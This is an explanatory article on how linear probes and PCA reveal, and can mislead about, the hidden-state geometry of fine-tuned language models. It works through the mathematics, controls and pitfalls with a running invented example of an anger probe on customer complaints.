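# Linear Probes and PCA on Fine-Tuned Language Models: What Hidden-State Geometry Can and Cannot Show

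## Hidden states, fine-tuning and the questions asked of them

Linear probing and principal component analysis (PCA) are methods for studying the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. In a language model, researchers use them to look for patterns among the vectors the model produces as it processes text, such as whether the vectors for true statements lie apart from those for false ones. Researchers often apply these methods to fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset, hoping to see what the extra training changed. The methods take little compute and can produce striking plots, but interpreting the plots correctly is harder because two groups of vectors can separate cleanly for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning.

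### From text to hidden states

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. For example, GPT-3's tokenizer splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Training compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to reduce the error.

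Virtually all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token and revise it layer by layer. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with about 14 billion weights, illustrates the scale. It has 40 layers and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), and each of its vectors holds d = 5,120 numbers (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, 2026).

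The computation starts with a lookup. For every token in the text, the model fetches a stored vector, the token's embedding. Write this as h(0, i), where i is the token's position in the text. Each layer then adds two vectors to what is already there. With layer and position written out, the update in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) is

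$$h(\ell, i) = h(\ell-1, i) + a(\ell, i) + f(\ell, i)$$

Here a is the output of the layer's attention block and f is the output of its feed-forward block. The vector h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position i. Many papers call it an activation or a representation. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so it produces 41 hidden states per token, one for the embedding and one after each layer.

The attention block moves information between tokens. At position i, it forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from that position and the ones before it, with weights that depend on their content. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities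 for the next token (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

What a hidden state can encode depends on its position in the text and its layer. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the message "My parcel is late again and nobody answers," the hidden state at "parcel" cannot reflect the words "nobody answers" at any layer, while the state at the final token can reflect the whole message. At layer 0, the vector for "late" is the same in every text, and only the later layers make it depend on context.

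The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) prefers this term to "embedding" and describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper also points out that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotated the whole 5,120-dimensional space and made the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly the same. So there is no reason to expect the 731st number of a hidden state to mean anything by itself. It is more natural to look for directions, which are weighted sums of all 5,120 numbers.

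In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture favours representing a property such as "angry" as a direction, despite the network's many nonlinear steps. Attention heads and the final conversion to word scores both read the residual stream through matrices, and anything that passes through such a linear readout has to sit in a subspace that is the same in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in a run where it had found no circular arrangement of the numbers, a linear classifier on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In runs where that arrangement did appear, the linear classifier succeeded. A network can therefore hold information in a form that linear tools miss. The theorem is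 weaker than its name ("Invariant Subspace Necessity") suggests, because it assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature. Whether anger is such a feature in a particular model still has to be measured.

Researchers can also record vectors outside the residual stream. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, recorded them at eight points inside each layer and found that the usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer, is often not the best for classification. Below, "hidden state" means the residual stream at the end of a layer unless otherwise stated.

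### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Qwen3's developers first trained it on about 36 trillion tokens of general text, then put it through several further stages to make it reason step by step and follow instructions. Someone who downloads the result and trains it on 20,000 customer complaints is adding one more, very small, stage. That last stage is the fine-tuning under study, and the model just before it is the base model. (Developers tend to reserve "base" for a model with no chat training. Here the word is relative: a chat model counts as the base model if the study starts from it.)

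Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. For large models this is expensive, and each new task produces another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the alternative that many of the studies discussed later rely on. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

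B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide matrix with r rows, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 26.2 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 81,920, or about 0.3% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. They adapted only the attention weights. Later work often adapts more of the model, and the adapters in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also cover the feed-forward matrices.

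LoRA sets B to zero at the start of training, so the fine-tuned model begins identical to the base model, and every later difference between their hidden states comes from the training. The correction BA can only produce outputs in r directions. A rank-8 adapter on a matrix that feeds the residual stream directly can therefore shift hidden states along at most eight new directions at that point, although later layers may turn this shift into a more complicated change.

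Neither kind of fine-tuning changes the architecture. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B still has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per vector, and it starts out with the base model's coordinates, so it is sensible to compare h(24, i) between the two models on the same text. The comparison would mean little for two models trained separately from scratch, because their coordinates need not correspond.

### The table of hidden states

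Every method in the following sections takes the same kind of input. The researcher collects n texts and gives each a label, such as "angry" or "calm". The model processes each text with its weights frozen, and the researcher keeps one vector per text, which is the hidden state at one chosen layer and position, most often the last token. These vectors form a table with n rows and d columns, and the researcher's labels go in a separate column.

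Sahoo and colleagues built such tables by running 750 reasoning problems through Qwen3-14B and keeping the hidden state at the last input token for every layer from 0 to 40. This gave 41 tables, each with 750 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 157 million numbers in all. Each table has far more columns than rows, which matters when fitting probes.

Some studies fill the rows differently. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over all of a text's content tokens, excluding special markers such as the start-of-text token. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, took the vector at the last token when a model processed a ready-made passage, but at the midpoint of the output when the model wrote a story itself. These choices, discussed in a later section, can change the result.

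Three tools are then used to analyse the table. A linear probe learns one weight per column, so that the weighted sum of a row predicts that row's label. PCA doesn't use the labels. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most, and plotting the rows along the first two gives a two-dimensional picture of the table. t-SNE doesn't use the labels either. It places each row as a point in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the table stay close in the picture.

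A probe gives each text a score, and researchers usually summarize how good the scores are with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for anger gives three angry messages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three calm ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The angry message scores higher in eight of the nine possible angry-calm pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe's direction is reversed.

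Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "angry" and "calm". This probe classifies four of the six messages correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and five at 0.35. However, a high AUROC can make a probe look better than it is when positives are rare. If 10 of 1,000 messages are angry, a probe that catches nine of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the calm ones will flag 108 messages, 99 of them calm.

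### Four questions about one result

In an invented example, a retailer fine-tunes Qwen3-14B with LoRA on 20,000 customer complaints, training it to name the product concerned and draft a reply. A researcher writes 200 angry messages and 200 calm ones, records the last token's hidden state at layer 24 for each, and fits a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out messages, and a PCA plot shows two clouds, with angry messages on the left and calm ones on the right. Concluding that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise anger would involve several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

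The first claim is that the hidden states contain information about anger. The probe's score on unseen messages is direct evidence for this, as long as the angry messages do not also differ in some simpler way, such as having more capital letters. A harder test is to apply the probe to messages from another source. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotions are linearly separable in hidden states and that its probes transfer well from one dataset to others, so a positive result here would be unsurprising.

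Anger can be easy for a probe to detect without being prominent in the hidden states. Suppose the means of the angry and calm groups are one unit apart along some direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each group. A probe that found this direction would separate the groups almost perfectly. Now suppose the hidden states also vary, for reasons unrelated to anger, with a variance of 1 along each of the other 5,119 directions. The anger direction has a variance of 0.26, about 0.005% of the total, so PCA would rank it last and a plot of the first two components would not show the separation. In the retailer's case, the two clouds do suggest that anger is prominent, but only among these 400 messages. The researcher chose them to differ in anger, and a random sample of the retailer's mail might vary mainly by product or length instead.

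A probe and a plot made from one model cannot show whether fine-tuning created the structure they reveal. Testing this requires running the same 400 messages through the base model and fitting a probe there too. If that probe scores 0.96, fine-tuning did very little to make anger more readable. There is good reason to expect a similar result. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions from small models with and without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and measured how similar the vectors were to one another. Lower similarity means more distinct emotions. When the models processed ready-made passages, the average similarity barely changed with tuning in Mistral 7B (0.597 before, 0.601 after) and fell modestly in Llama-3.2-3B (0.668 to 0.596). When the models wrote stories themselves, it again barely changed in Mistral (0.439 to 0.442) but fell sharply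 in Llama (0.633 to 0.441). Training can thus sharpen a distinction that was already there, by an amount that depends on the model and the method of measurement.

The last question is whether the model uses the information in its hidden states, since some of it may have no effect on what the model writes. Millière cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular linguistic information from a model's hidden states and found that how well a probe can read a property is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it. Testing for use requires adding the anger direction to the hidden states while the model runs (steering), or removing it (ablation), and observing how the output changes. The result depends on which behaviour is tested. Removing the direction might leave the retailer's product labels unchanged but make the drafted replies less apologetic, in which case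 the model uses the anger information when drafting replies but not when labelling products.

Such interventions do work, at least for tone. Jeong steered GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from aggressive towards calm. Doubling the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the probability of anger that a separate classifier assigned to the output from 0.945 to 0.041. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly clear effect from pushing hidden states along a joy–anger direction, and three raters who did not know the condition agreed on the shift. But the push towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity, so it is hard to say whether the model was expressing anger or breaking down. The GPT-2 result also shows that the last two questions can have different answers, because the model had no instruction tuning and no training on a complaints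 dataset, yet its output still depended on a direction for calm.

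## What a linear probe's score measures

Linear probing took shape in research on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the vector h that a network computes at one layer and trained a separate classifier on it:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

This training changes only W and b and leaves the network as it was. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell at nearly every block, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last of 16 blocks.

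The fall occurs because later layers put information about the photograph into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily, and the probe's score measures how far this has gone. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can lose information but never gain any. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference in form by comparing a picture of a lion with the hexadecimal digits that encode it. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person would recognize the lion only in the picture.

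Some of this happens without training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Two ways of finding a direction

With only two labels, the softmax classifier is the same as logistic regression. It converts a hidden state into a probability, for example that a message is angry:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

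Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p(h_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where y is 1 for an angry message and 0 for a calm one. The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The last term, the regulariser, penalises large weights. Without it, the fit would never settle on data that a probe can separate perfectly, because doubling all the weights would push every probability closer to 0 or 1 and reduce the sum again. With it, the function has a single minimum, so anyone who repeats the fit gets the same probe.

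The difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. Its direction is the average hidden state of the angry messages minus the average for the calm ones, and its threshold is halfway between the two averages.

The two methods give the same direction if the hidden states within each class vary equally in all directions, but they can differ a lot if the variation is correlated. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers. Angry messages average (1, 0) and calm ones (−1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The difference of means is (2, 0), which ignores the second number because its average is the same in both classes. Logistic regression does use it. With Gaussian noise and plenty of data, its weights approach a multiple of

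$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{angry}} - \mu_{\text{calm}}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within a class. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number cancels much of the noise in the first. Take a calm message that noise of (1.5, 1.5) has moved to (0.5, 1.5). The difference-of-means probe gives it a positive score and wrongly labels it angry. Logistic regression computes 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.7 and labels it calm. Over many messages, the difference of means is right 84% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.92, and logistic regression is right 95% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.99. Their directions are 39° apart.

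Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found an even larger gap in a real model. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, most about events after its training data ended, and compared the hidden states just before its 147 refusals with those just before its 402 wrong answers. The probe's direction and the difference of means were 63° apart. The difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two principal components, where the wrong answers were most spread out, but the probe's direction did not. Kazei also passed both directions through the model's output layer to see which words they favoured. The probe's direction favoured "as", the first word of refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", while the difference of means favoured both "as" and words like "current" and "currently". Researchers who report "the refusal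 direction" therefore need to say how they found it.

### Perfect fits to random labels

In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points into two classes, whatever their labels, unless all three lie on one line. With four points, it can do so for 14 of the 16 possible labellings. Cover (1965) gave the general count. For n points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

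$$C(n, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

A hyperplane is the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane separates the first n points under some labelling, it also separates n + 1 points for at least one label of the new point. Both labels work if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a small shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a fixed point removes one dimension, so both labels work for C(n, d − 1) of the labellings. This gives C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

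For up to d + 1 points, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. Each hidden state in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, so a hyperplane can perfectly separate the two classes under any labelling of up to 5,121 texts. For example, a researcher could label 1,000 texts by tossing a coin and still find a hyperplane that separates heads from tails. At 9,700 texts, a hyperplane can still separate the classes for practically all labellings, and at 10,242 for exactly half. These text counts would be lower if the hidden states were confined to fewer dimensions. But with only 400 messages, the retailer's researcher should expect a perfect fit to the training data whatever the labels mean.

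A probe's accuracy on its own training texts is therefore almost useless as evidence. Cover also found that a new point's classification is likely to be ambiguous unless the number of training points exceeds the capacity of the separating surfaces, which for hyperplanes is about twice the number of dimensions. With fewer points, hyperplanes that fit the training texts equally well can classify a new text differently. Regularisation favours hyperplanes with small weights, but only a test on other texts can show whether the selected hyperplane classifies new texts well.

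Researchers usually run this test by cross-validation. The retailer's researcher could split the 400 messages into five groups of 80, fit the probe on four groups and score it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has served as the test set. If the labels were set by coin toss, accuracy on a group of 80 would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. If the researcher wrote each calm message by rewording an angry one, both versions should go in the same group so that the probe isn't tested on near-copies of its training texts.

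A permutation test measures how high a score can get by luck. The researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole analysis many times, counting how often the shuffled labels give a score as high as the real ones. Each repeat has to include every choice the researcher made. Kazei, for example, reported the best of 29 layers, and the best of 29 noisy scores tends to be above chance even when there is nothing to find. Shuffling the labels showed that a probe's lead of about one percentage point over its baseline was not evidence of anything. For probes that predict a number instead of a class, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) divides the probe's error by its average error over ten shuffles and subtracts the result from 1. A value of 0.75 means that the probe's error with the real labels is a quarter of its average error with shuffled labels.

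Another protection is to give the probe fewer numbers to fit. Kazei rescaled the 2,048 columns, used PCA to reduce them to 16, and fitted logistic regression to those, so each probe had 17 numbers to fit instead of 2,049. Kazei used only the training part of each split for both the rescaling and the PCA. PCA ignores the labels, so including the test texts in it would do less damage than, say, using them to select the columns that best predict the labels, but the test would no longer be independent. However, PCA can discard a feature that varies little. This seems to have mattered little in Kazei's data, since using anywhere from 4 to 64 components changed the best accuracies by no more than five percentage points.

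Even a probe that does well on held-out texts may have an unreliable direction. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted probes with 2,049 parameters to only 64 sentences for each of six moral categories, such as care and fairness, and then compared the angles between the probes' directions. To check that these angles were meaningful, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs 200 times and refitted the probe each time. A direction counted as stable only if its average cosine similarity with the refitted directions was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

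### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out texts doesn't rule out memorisation if the same items appear in both the training and test texts. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe that can identify individual words could score well by memorising their usual tags.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability directly. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The following results are for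 the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates today's transformers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger neural network could have learned almost any list of words, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of limiting what probes can learn at the time, but selectivity fell slightly with it here, to 4.1.

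Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because probes can identify words more easily there.

Accuracy on the control task may depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. In its experiments, a probe that works through prompts reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that identifies the word makes the random task easy for many kinds of probe, so low selectivity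 doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes from the probe alone.

The retailer's case needs a different control because each message occurs only once, so a probe can't memorise labels for held-out messages. The researcher could assign random labels by product, so that every message about kettles is labelled angry and every message about lamps is labelled calm. Accuracy on held-out messages would then measure how well the probe can use the product to predict the label.

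*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when the researchers copy it into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but breaks the link between each state and its label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

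A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property itself. If the angry messages contain more capital letters, a probe that detects capitals will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity, but it goes too far in treating a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

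### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagreed with the preference for simple probes altogether. They defined probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the hidden state R:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the retailer's 200 angry and 200 calm messages, H(T) is one bit. On new texts, a probe's average log loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the hidden states must contain at least 0.7 bits of information about anger, and if a neural network has a loss of 0.2 bits, they must contain at least 0.8. The probe with the lower loss always gives the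 better estimate, however complicated it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding the answer, and no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

Under the same definition, a model's hidden states can't contain more information about the label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. If no two texts produce exactly the same hidden state, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle recover the text from the hidden state, so the two contain the same amount of information about the label. In that case, if the messages contain information about anger, we already know that the hidden states do too.

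The retailer's base model and fine-tuned model process the same 400 messages, so under this assumption their hidden states contain equal information about anger. Fine-tuning may still have made that information easier to extract, so that a simpler probe or fewer examples will do. Alain and Bengio use their lion example to make the same point.

Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show the difference between information and ease of extraction. They compared BERT, a transformer from 2018 whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. In English, probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's. But in Basque they left 0.36 bits with BERT's and 0.29 with fastText's, which would be impossible if the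 estimates were exact. With a limited training set, the probes had more trouble extracting the information from BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one.

### Accuracy against complexity

Ranking hidden states by how well the simplest probes do on them is a poor method, because it can favor representations that contain no information about context. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) tested one-hot codes, which represent each word with a 1 in its own column and 0 everywhere else. These codes contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, but they beat BERT at predicting parts of speech if only simplicity counts. The identity of the word is most of what a probe needs for this task, and a one-hot code makes it trivial to extract.

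"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposes fitting many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the area under the frontier summarises how easily probes can extract the information. The paper measures a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. It also uses a measure that applies to any type of probe, which is the probe's accuracy on training data with shuffled labels. BERT's advantage over simpler vectors was small for labelling single words but large for dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence.

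Most of these measures are of little use for the retailer's probe. It has a single row of weights, so its rank is always 1, and by Cover's result it will fit shuffled labels perfectly without regularisation. The nuclear norm of a single row is its length, ‖w‖, which is what the regulariser limits. The researcher could vary λ and plot held-out AUROC against ‖w‖ for both models, after rescaling their hidden states to the same size. If the fine-tuned model's curve rises at a smaller ‖w‖, fine-tuning has made anger easier to extract, even if both curves end at 0.97.

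A proposal by Voita and Titov combines accuracy and complexity in a single number, the description length. Imagine sending the 400 labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Sending them one by one takes 400 bits. It may be cheaper to send a probe first and then only the information needed to correct its predictions:

$$L = -\log_2 p(W) - \sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid h_i, W)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels given the probe. If a linear probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels take 61 bits, and if the weights take 100, the total is 161. A neural network that raises the probability to 0.95 cuts the labels to 30 bits, but if its weights take 300, the total rises to 330. The weakness, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out, is that the number of bits for the weights depends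 on a prior, which is the researcher's assumption about which weights are likely, and a different prior can favour a different probe.

### Why linear readout works and what it misses

The success of linear probes fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In its simplest form, the hidden state in a context c is

$$h(c) = \alpha(c)\, d + \eta(c)$$

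where d is the same direction in every context, α(c) is the strength of the concept, and η(c) is everything else, at right angles to d. Researchers first saw such patterns in vectors for single words. In Word2Vec, a word-vector model from 2013, as Millière describes, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" leads to a point closest to "queen". The step from "walk" to "walked" also runs parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam".

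Saurez and colleagues trace linear structure to the linear readouts inside a transformer. They add that a model has too few dimensions to give every token its own perpendicular direction. Qwen3-14B, for example, scores 151,669 tokens from 5,120 numbers. It is efficient for related tokens to share directions, so "furious" and "livid" have a common direction for anger plus others that distinguish them. Saurez and colleagues also cite work by Jiang and colleagues that attributes linear structure to next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent. Both explanations could be true.

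A successful probe is only weak support for the hypothesis, which requires the same direction to work in every context. A direction that a probe finds in complaints about parcels might fail on arguments about politics. Without fitting a probe, Saurez and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's vector for a class name, such as "France", with its vectors for texts that only imply the class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For emotions, the name's vector was closer to examples of its own class than to those of other classes in 89.6% of attention heads. Overfitting can't explain this result, but it covers only the outputs of attention heads, not the residual stream.

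A linear probe can fail completely even when the hidden state contains the information needed to separate the classes. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 if a message's wording is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the second is 1 if the situation is good and −1 if it is bad. A message is sarcastic when the two numbers disagree. Sarcastic messages then lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and sincere ones at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four groups are the same size, both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Logistic regression learns zero weights and has an AUROC of 0.5. The product of the two numbers still separates the classes perfectly, because it is −1 for every sarcastic message and 1 for every sincere one.

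A small neural network would solve this task, but it is debatable whether the model represents sarcasm or the probe computes it from two other features. Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes applies here, while in Pimentel and colleagues' view the information is present and the better probe has found it. The model's own feed-forward blocks are also nonlinear, so a later layer could combine the two features and give sarcasm its own direction. Cases where a nonlinear probe does much better may be uncommon for simple grammatical properties. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) found that nonlinear probes had only a modest advantage over linear ones for properties such as number, gender and tense in a multilingual version of BERT.

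## What PCA and t-SNE plots preserve and distort

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has already named. Because PCA and t-SNE ignore the labels, their plots could in principle show structure that nobody thought to look for. But both methods reduce each text to two numbers, which loses most of what the hidden states contain. A PCA plot keeps only two directions, and t-SNE preserves few distances other than those between close neighbours.

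### PCA step by step

The first step is to centre the table by subtracting the average hidden state h̄ from every row. The second is to compute the covariance matrix of the n rows:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(h_i - \bar{h})^\top$$

For Qwen3-14B this matrix has 5,120 rows and columns, and its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the hidden state. The variance along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. To find the direction that makes this as large as possible, we set the derivative of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero, which gives

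$$Cv = \lambda v$$

A vector v that C stretches without turning is an eigenvector of C, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. Here λ is also the variance along v, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. Each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Projecting each centred row onto the first two components gives the text's two coordinates in the plot. A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

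Course notes from SOCR, a statistics teaching project at the University of Michigan, also derive PCA by minimising reconstruction error. By Pythagoras' theorem, a row's squared length equals its squared coordinate along v plus its squared distance from the line through v. The squared length doesn't depend on v, so the line that captures the most variance also lies closest to the data.

PCA projection never increases distances, so if the angry and calm messages are three units apart in a PCA plot, they are at least three units apart in the full space. Overlap in the plot is much weaker evidence that two groups are close, because they may be far apart along a component that isn't plotted. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, since if v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and a second run of the software may put the angry messages on the right instead of the left.

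### A feature that the plot hides

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, each holding one independent feature. The first feature is 3 or −3, the second is 2 or −2, and the third is 0.5 or −0.5, with both values equally common. Each number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to its variance.

| Feature | Variance with noise | Share of variance | Errors of a probe with its threshold at 0 |
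|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 9.01 | 68% | practically none |
| ±2 | 4.01 | 30% | practically none |
| ±0.5 | 0.26 | 2% | about 1 in 3.5 million |

PCA finds the three axes in this order. The first two components account for 98% of the variance, and plotting them shows four tight clusters at the corners of a rectangle. Each cluster contains equal numbers of texts with each value of the third feature, so the plot shows no sign of that feature. A probe classifies it almost perfectly, because a value of 0.5 is five standard deviations of noise from the threshold. Small networks trained on known features develop a similar imbalance, as the next section describes.

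The shares also depend on how much noise there is in the other dimensions. If the same noise filled all 5,120 dimensions of a hidden state, its total variance would be 51, and the three features' shares would fall to 14%, 6% and 0.4%, although a probe could read the features just as easily.

PCA recovered the features' directions here because they were perpendicular and had different variances. If the first two features both had values of ±3, every direction in their plane would have the same variance, and chance differences in the sample would determine the axes. Principal components are computed from the covariance matrix, which very different datasets can share. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

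### Texts, centring and scale

The choice of texts can reverse the ranking. If the researcher keeps only texts where the first feature is 3 and the second is 2, those two numbers vary only through noise. The third feature's share then rises from 2% to 93%, although neither the model nor the feature has changed.

Balancing the labels has a similar but milder effect. If a feature shifts hidden states by a distance a and occurs in a fraction p of the texts, it adds a²p(1 − p) to the variance. Half of the retailer's 400 messages are angry, so anger adds 0.25a². If 2% of the retailer's ordinary mail is angry, anger adds about 0.02a² there, roughly a thirteenth as much.

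A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version must also choose which hidden states to fit PCA to. If each model gets its own PCA, the two plots have different axes, and they may look different for that reason alone. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, point out that a PCA fitted to one set of hidden states can be reused on another, with the same axis limits. But axes fitted to the base model can miss a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses. Axes fitted to both models together can show two clouds just because fine-tuning shifted every message's hidden state by the same amount, whether the message was angry or calm. It is worth making both plots, one with the base model's axes and one with the joint axes.

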